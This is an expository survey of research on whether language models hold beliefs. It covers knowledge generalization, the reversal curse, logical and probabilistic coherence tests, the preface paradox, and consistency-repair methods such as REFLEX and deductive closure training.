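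Some of a model's existing knowledge supports new learning better than the rest. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) gave each continent an arbitrary animal, such as the crab for Europe, and taught models the animals of some places without mentioning continents. If the consequence carries over, a model that has learned "crab" for Paris will also give "crab" for Munich. Across 70 relations like this one, success depended strongly on whether a simple linear probe could read the original answer (here, the continent) from the model's representation of the place. The correlation was between 0.87 and 0.92 within each of eleven models, and remained at least 0.70 after controlling for how well the model recalled the original facts, how many there were, and how common the places were in training text.

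Mehri and Schütze call a fact *inert* if a model can state it but not build on it. The new labels don't follow logically from anything the model was told, so this doesn't test entailment. But it shows that a correct answer to a direct question is weak evidence of what else the model can do with the fact.

The arrangement of the training text also affects how well a model combines facts from different documents. To save computation, developers usually join several documents into one training sequence. In *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*, Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025) trained small models on encyclopedia articles, presented singly or in groups, and then on questions that require several articles. Llama 3.2 3B answered 79% of one set of questions correctly when trained with six articles per sequence, compared with 62% when trained with one. On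 another set, training with ten articles per sequence gave worse results than training with six. Grouping helped only if the model could draw on one article while processing the next, and if the groups changed with every round of training.

Each group contained articles for the same question, so training often put the premises side by side. The models also wrote out the articles they recalled before answering. Grouping reduced errors in these recalled articles from 22% to 5% on the first set, so much of the benefit may have come from better recall of the premises rather than better inference.

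### What a missing consequence shows

When a model fails to give a consequence of what it has been taught, it may lack one of the premises, it may be unable to retrieve a premise from the cue in the question, or it may retrieve both premises but not combine them. A wrong answer to a question that requires both premises looks the same in all three cases, but further questions can distinguish them.

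| What the experimenter asks | Premise not held | Premise not retrieved from this cue | Premises not combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| each premise, worded as in training | wrong | right | right |
| each premise, from the cue in the combined question | wrong | wrong | right |
| the combined question, with written steps | wrong | often wrong | right |

Another useful test is to put the premises in the prompt, since a correct answer then suggests that the problem lies in how the model stores or retrieves them. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen and colleagues found that a system could draw many of the conclusions it otherwise missed when the relevant training text was always put back into its prompt. This shows that the text contained enough information, but not that the weights did, because the prompt supplied the premise again.

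In the reversal curse, a model that has learned a fact in one order fails to produce it in the other. GPT-3 could usually complete a fact in the order it had learned, and it could reverse a sentence in its prompt, so it lacked a way to get from the description to the name. One could check this by giving it the names and asking what each person is known for. If it named the right film when given "Daphne Barrington", the fact was already in its weights. Similarly, people may have to recite part of the alphabet to find out which letter comes before Q.

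The failures Balesni and colleagues found on two-hop questions about invented facts belong mostly in the last column, because the models recalled each fact and answered correctly when they could write out their reasoning. But within a single pass, it is hard to distinguish a failure to retrieve from a failure to combine. A model may retrieve the bridge entity in a form that doesn't work as a cue for the next fact, which could count as either.

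A model can also use its weights and its prompt together, and knowledge that is almost useless on its own can help considerably when the prompt supplies the same facts. Detkov and colleagues tested this with chains of six facts, given in the prompt under their real names. The models got 36% to 71% right, compared with 4% to 29% when invented names made memory useless and 2% to 6% from memory alone.

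Human recall also depends on cues. Berglund and colleagues point out that people find it harder to recall a sequence backwards than forwards, and that other primates often fail to reverse what they have learned in one order. Someone who can't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son may still know who Tom Cruise's mother is. Nobody would take the failure to name the son as showing that they don't know the mother, so it would be unfair to hold a model to a stricter standard.

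But a person who has just learned who directed a film can normally answer the question in either direction, and Berglund and colleagues know of no human effect as stark as the one they found. Human lapses also tend to be temporary, and a hint or a second attempt often helps. GPT-3 failed on every wording of the reversed question and gave the right name no higher probability than any other. This failure is better evidence that GPT-3 didn't believe the reversed statement than a human lapse would be, even if it isn't evidence against its believing the original.

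## Consistency between answers as evidence of belief

A model that believes Tesla died at 86 should not also say that he died at 79. Many tests for belief check for this kind of consistency. They compare a model's answers with one another instead of with the facts, so they work even when nobody knows the facts. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give the example of the number of stars in the Milky Way. Nobody knows whether it is even or odd, but a model that is 90% confident of each has made a mistake.

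### Consistency, closure and coherence

A set of answers is logically consistent if all of them could be true together. It is closed under known implications if, whenever the model accepts *p* and accepts that *p* implies *q*, it also accepts *q*. (The standard logic of knowledge demands closure under every implication, noticed or not.)

A model can meet either standard and fail the other. Suppose a model states both facts about Tesla and radon, agrees that they settle the combined question, and then answers that question with "I don't know". It has not contradicted itself, because "I don't know" makes no claim about any element, but its answers are not closed. Conversely, a model that says "yes" to every yes-or-no question gives closed answers but constantly contradicts itself.

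Probabilistic coherence is the corresponding standard for degrees of confidence. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, call a list of confidences coherent if a single probability distribution could produce all of them. Two simple consequences are

P(*A*) + P(not *A*) = 1 and P(*A* and *B*) ≤ P(*A*).

A model can pass these two checks and still give inconsistent probabilities. Suppose it gives tomorrow an 80% chance of being warm, a 70% chance of being rainy, and a 40% chance of being both. The last figure is lower than each of the others, as it should be. But the chance of warm or rainy weather would then be 80 + 70 − 40 = 110%, which is impossible.

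Hess and Levine measure incoherence by the distance to the nearest coherent list of probabilities. If a model is 70% confident that the answer is radon and 50% confident that it isn't, the nearest coherent pair, measured by squared differences, is 60% and 40%. They also cite a theorem that explains why incoherence is a fault. Suppose each forecast is penalized by the square of its distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The coherent pair then gets a lower penalty whether or not the answer is radon. If it is, the incoherent pair's penalty is 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34 and the coherent pair's is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. If it isn't, the penalties are 0.74 and 0.72.

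A model can give consistent answers without inference, and even without a belief. The model that remembered "radon" from a trivia page may also know both single facts, and its three answers would then fit together without any inference. In the guessing game in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026), the belief may be missing too. One model receives ten numbers and is asked to secretly choose one, and another model tries to find it with yes-or-no questions. The choice appears nowhere in the text, so the first model may never have made one. It could say that its number is even, then that it is above 50, and at the end name whichever of the ten still fits. Its answers would be consistent even though it had no number in mind when the game began.

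### The preface paradox

It can even be rational not to believe everything that follows from one's beliefs. In 1965 the logician D. C. Makinson described an author who believes every claim in a book but writes in the preface that the book is bound to contain errors. The author seems sensible, even though the claims and the preface can't all be true.

An author can reasonably believe each claim in a book while also believing that at least one of them is false. If the book makes 100 independent claims and the author is 99% confident of each, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the author should be about 63% confident that at least one is false. These confidences are coherent, but if the author has to answer "true" or "false" to each claim and then to all of them together, the answers will be inconsistent. Similarly, a language model that accepts 100 statements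 one at a time but rejects their conjunction may be reasoning well.

The excuse has limits, because the doubt about a conclusion can never exceed the doubts about its premises added together:

1 − P(*q*) ≤ (1 − P(*p*₁)) + … + (1 − P(*pₙ*)).

With two premises at 99% each, a coherent reasoner must be at least 98% confident of the conclusion. The paradox therefore doesn't excuse the polonium model if it is nearly certain of both facts. With 100 premises at 99%, the doubts can add up to 100%, so the premises no longer require any confidence in the conclusion. Closure tests are fair when the premises are few and the model is sure of them.

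*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) tests whether a model that accepts both *A* and "*A* implies *B*" also accepts *B*. It leaves out cases where the model doesn't accept both premises, so a missing premise can't cause a failure. Among the Claude models of the time, larger ones were somewhat more coherent, though Claude 1.2 was an exception and did best of all.

### Four criteria for a belief-like representation

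Herrmann and Levinstein look for beliefs inside the model, partly because a standard way of measuring people's beliefs doesn't work. One can find out how confident people are by offering them bets, but a model can't collect its winnings, and it is unclear whether it would want them. They propose that an internal representation is belief-like to the degree that it meets four criteria:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right on matters where one would expect the model to know the truth.
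- **Coherence:** it roughly obeys logic and probability, stays the same when a sentence is reworded, and extends to combinations of sentences.
- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading it works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use:** the model relies on it in deciding what to output.

Accuracy alone is too weak as evidence of belief. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that classified simple statements as true or false with high accuracy, but their statements contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had evidently found something that only correlated with truth in the original sentences.

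Coherence alone is also too weak to establish belief, because properties other than truth obey the laws of logic. For example, the statements that are true in the world of a detailed novel form a consistent set, and a model could keep track of them without believing any of them.

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four criteria with probes. Large models did well on accuracy, and their behaviour changed reliably when the researchers changed their activity along the directions the probes had found, which is evidence of use. Training the probes on varied data gave directions that worked across subjects. Coherence was only moderate. The models' beliefs may be only moderately coherent, but errors in the probes would also make coherent beliefs look less coherent than they are.

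A model could satisfy all four criteria without deriving anything if it had memorised every consequence separately.

### What recent tests of consistency measure

Stated confidences can look coherent for a bad reason. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) tested a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with a set of measures they call CoherenceBench. One measure uses two-hop questions. Answering the whole question correctly requires answering its second half correctly, so a model should be at least as confident about the second half, once given the answer to the first, as it is about the whole question.

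When the researchers used confidence scores that were nearly always close to 100%, the model broke this rule on only 4.9% of questions, but a model that is certain of everything can hardly break it. The same kind of score failed badly on another test. The model's stated confidences in its different answers to a single question should add up to 1, but they added up to about 6 on average.

Matta and colleagues also measured confidence by asking each question 16 times and counting how often the model gave its most common answer. By this measure, the model broke the rule on 31% of questions. They attribute this to incoherence in the model itself, but chance could explain a good part of the 31%. If a model gave its most common answer 80% of the time in both conditions, the count for the whole question would be higher in about 41% of comparisons by chance alone. They report that many of the violations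 were substantial, which chance explains less well. They also say that violations can be blamed on the model's beliefs only if the measure gives the same result for paraphrases. Their measure did not meet this condition, since rewording a question changed the measured confidence by 16 percentage points on average.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, deals with chance more carefully and tests newer models. In one item, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and the model sees how reliable they have been in the past. It has to estimate the probability of closure, the probability that one of the sources, a newspaper, is careful, and the probability of closure in each case. These must satisfy

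P(closure) = P(careful) · P(closure | careful) + P(careless) · P(closure | careless),

which for the correct values is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Each question went to the model in a separate conversation, so it could not adjust one answer to fit the others.

The two sides differed by only 1.5 percentage points on average for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Potash repeated some items in three wordings to separate unstable answers from lasting conflicts. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had equally large differences at first, but GLM's mostly changed with the wording, while Gemini's often persisted across wordings. Asking again and averaging the answers would help with unstable answers but not with lasting conflicts.

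Still, the good results do not show that these models derived any of their answers from the others. The models could reason before answering, and each answer could have come directly from the records. Answers that are all correct agree with each other, which is why all seven models were almost perfectly coherent when the records stated every probability and the item was a plain calculation.

In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) designed a test to separate consistency from ability. A model asked for the capital of France before and after a long discussion will say "Paris" both times because it knows the answer. The test therefore uses multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct, so knowledge can't explain why a model keeps its first choice as the text continues. Size alone did not make models more consistent.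 Further training on code and mathematics made them more consistent in this sense but also increased their logical failures. Keeping to a belief and drawing the right conclusions from it therefore seem to be partly separate abilities.

An earlier study, *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2023), took a similar approach, using questions with more than one correct answer. The models' answers were consistent 67% to 82% of the time on average. Even when their answers were consistent, the models usually assigned considerable probability to inconsistent ones. A model can therefore give the same answer twice despite having nearly given a different one both times.

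### Conflicts that come from wording or context

Two answers that seem to conflict may answer different questions. In one test, a model had to say which kind of water reservoir could always provide fresh water. The expected answer was mountain glaciers, but a system built on the model rejected it because glaciers will not always exist. That is a reasonable reading of "always", and it makes the rejection consistent with the statement that glaciers provide fresh water.

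The context can also change the information a model answers from. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs’ Stated Belief?*, studied how persuasive conversations shift the beliefs that six models state about facts, medicine and social bias. If a user persuades a model that Tesla died at 87, its later answer "francium" (element 87) conflicts with what it said at the start but follows from what it now accepts. This is a change of mind rather than a contradiction, though the model may have been too easy to persuade.

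Some cases require a standard of consistency that covers changes of mind. *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* proposes that a model should not, on average, give in to challenges more often when it is more confident in its answer. Both stubborn and compliant models can meet this standard.

If Chalmers is right that a user talks to an entity tied to one conversation, conflicting answers from separate conversations are more like a disagreement between people than a contradiction. They would still count against the claim that the weights hold one lasting belief. An experimenter can at least find out how much of the conflict is due to chance by repeating the identical question before changing its wording.

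### Systems that repair a model's answers

Some researchers have tried to make models consistent instead of only testing them. In *Language Models with Rationality*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023) describe REFLEX, a program that works on top of a language model. For each possible answer to a multiple-choice question, the model first produces statements that would together imply it. The model then classifies each statement and the implication as true or false, with a degree of confidence. REFLEX adds the negation of each statement and repeats the process for the new statements. The resulting network, called a belief graph, averages over 350 statements per question.

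The graphs contained clear failures of closure. For example, the model accepted that heating ice makes it melt and that melting leaves a puddle. Much like Carroll's tortoise, it also accepted that these two statements imply that heating ice leaves a puddle, but it called that conclusion false.

A second program, a constraint solver, then looks for the cheapest way to remove the conflicts. Reversing an answer or giving up an implication costs as much as the model's confidence in it, and the solver minimises

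total cost = confidence in the reversed answers + confidence in the abandoned implications.

Suppose the model was 90% confident of the first statement about ice, 80% of the second, 90% of the implication, and 60% that heating ice does not leave a puddle. Reversing the last answer restores consistency while overriding the least confidence. If the model had been 85% confident of that answer, the solver would have reversed the second one instead.

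On three test collections, the original model accepted a rule's conclusion in 86% to 88% of the cases where it accepted the rule's premises. With REFLEX, it did so in about 96% of cases, but the share of correct answers changed by at most one percentage point. Repairs can spread errors as well as remove them. For example, the model was confident that river deltas are reservoirs and that reservoirs can always provide fresh water, so REFLEX reversed the model's correct judgment that deltas can't.

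*Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that changes the model itself through fine-tuning. The method starts with a few statements from a trusted source or from the model. The model generates further statements that these imply or contradict, and estimates how likely each statement is to be true. The method then picks the most probable assignment of "true" and "false" that is consistent with the implications and contradictions, and fine-tunes the model on that assignment.

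The table shows how well Llama-2-7B judged factual claims when all the training statements came from the model itself. The last column gives the variation over three runs.

| Training | Correct (%) | Variation |
|---|---|---|
| none, four examples in the prompt | 71.7 | ±0.0 |
| its initial statements only | 80.0 | ±4.6 |
| with consequences and contradictions, no consistency check | 77.5 | ±2.8 |
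| with consequences, contradictions and the check | 83.5 | ±3.0 |

Most of the gain appeared without any added consequences, and the difference between 80.0% and 83.5% is within the variation between runs. The consistency check seems to matter more, since adding consequences without it did not improve on the initial statements.

Akyürek and colleagues call a model closed under deduction if the statements to which it assigns high probability are compatible, and if it also assigns high probability to whatever each of them implies. Their formal conditions concern pairs of statements, so they don't require high confidence in a conclusion that needs 100 premises. This is an advantage because, as the preface paradox illustrates, it can be reasonable to be confident in each of many premises but not in what they jointly imply.

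### Whether the repaired beliefs were there before

REFLEX leaves the language model unchanged, so the model would presumably give the same wrong answer about the ice if asked again without the program. Kassner and colleagues therefore credit the consistent beliefs to the whole system. Aaronson's check, which is to consider what the helper program could do without the model, supports dividing the credit, since the model supplied the statements and implications and the solver combined them.

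The solver's output doesn't show that the model was committed to the conclusion about the puddle all along, because a commitment in Levi's sense can also be met by giving up a premise. The model's four judgments about ice are logically inconsistent, but logic doesn't determine which to reject. The solver's penalty rule determines that, and a different rule could have produced a different "real belief" from the same answers.

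Deductive closure training puts the consequence in a model's weights, and the model may then believe it in any sense in which it believes other things. Before the training, the model could only generate the consequence when prompted for implications, which is closer to Audi's disposition to believe. After the training, it can recall the consequence instead of deriving it, as with the remedy for the reversal curse.

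### Whether models ought to be consistent

All these tests treat inconsistency as a failing. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) ask whether they should. Contradictory beliefs make a person irrational, but the norms of rationality don't apply to a toaster, which is *arational*. If those norms don't apply to language models either, a model's contradictions may inconvenience users without being errors of reasoning.

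For Hofweber and colleagues, the answer depends on whether models have beliefs, which takes more than representing the world. Imagining also represents the world, but there is nothing wrong with falsely imagining that one is a head chef, whereas a false belief is defective just because it is false. If a model has only learned to predict text, the purpose of its internal states is to predict text. A false representation that predicted the text well would not be defective, so it would not be a belief. If people then train the model further by rewarding truthful answers, truth may become part of the purpose of its internal states, and norms of coherence can then apply.

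This makes a model's training history decisive. But people reward answers that seem true to them during training, so by the same reasoning the model's states might aim only at seeming true. Herrmann and Levinstein raise a different objection to arguments that start from a system's training goal. Evolution selected humans for reproducing, not for having true beliefs, yet people still track the truth in many areas because it is useful. Hofweber and colleagues could answer that tracking the truth is different from having truth as one's standard. They would then need to explain how human beliefs acquired that standard, and why training on prediction could not give it to a model in the same way.

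A more optimistic case for models as believers comes from a 2023 experiment. In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, Betz and Richardson trained small models from scratch on an artificial language in which one can only say which of two items comes first in an order. Each training text was consistent, but the models' degrees of belief were not, possibly because the texts disagreed with one another. Suppose three texts give the orders *A*–*B*–*C*, *B*–*C*–*A* and *C*–*A*–*B*. Two of the three put *A* before *B*, two put *B* before *C*, and two put *C* before *A*. A model that learns the majority view on each pair will learn three claims that cannot all be true.

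The models then generated texts expressing their provisional beliefs and trained on those texts. This gradually made their degrees of belief more coherent. When they learned something new about the order, continued self-training also updated their beliefs about related pairs, roughly as the rules of probability require. That is better evidence of inference than a fixed set of consistent answers, because the other answers changed when a premise did.

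Betz and Richardson conclude that such models can count as epistemic agents, which hold beliefs and revise them rationally. They point out that a system like REFLEX could not show this, because its designers built the consistency in, whereas their own models had no module that enforced the rules. A spreadsheet that updates probabilities correctly is also coherent, but hardly anyone thinks it believes what its cells contain. Betz and Richardson's models, unlike the spreadsheet, learned to be coherent from text, but someone who denies that the spreadsheet has beliefs may not think that the origin of the coherence makes the difference.
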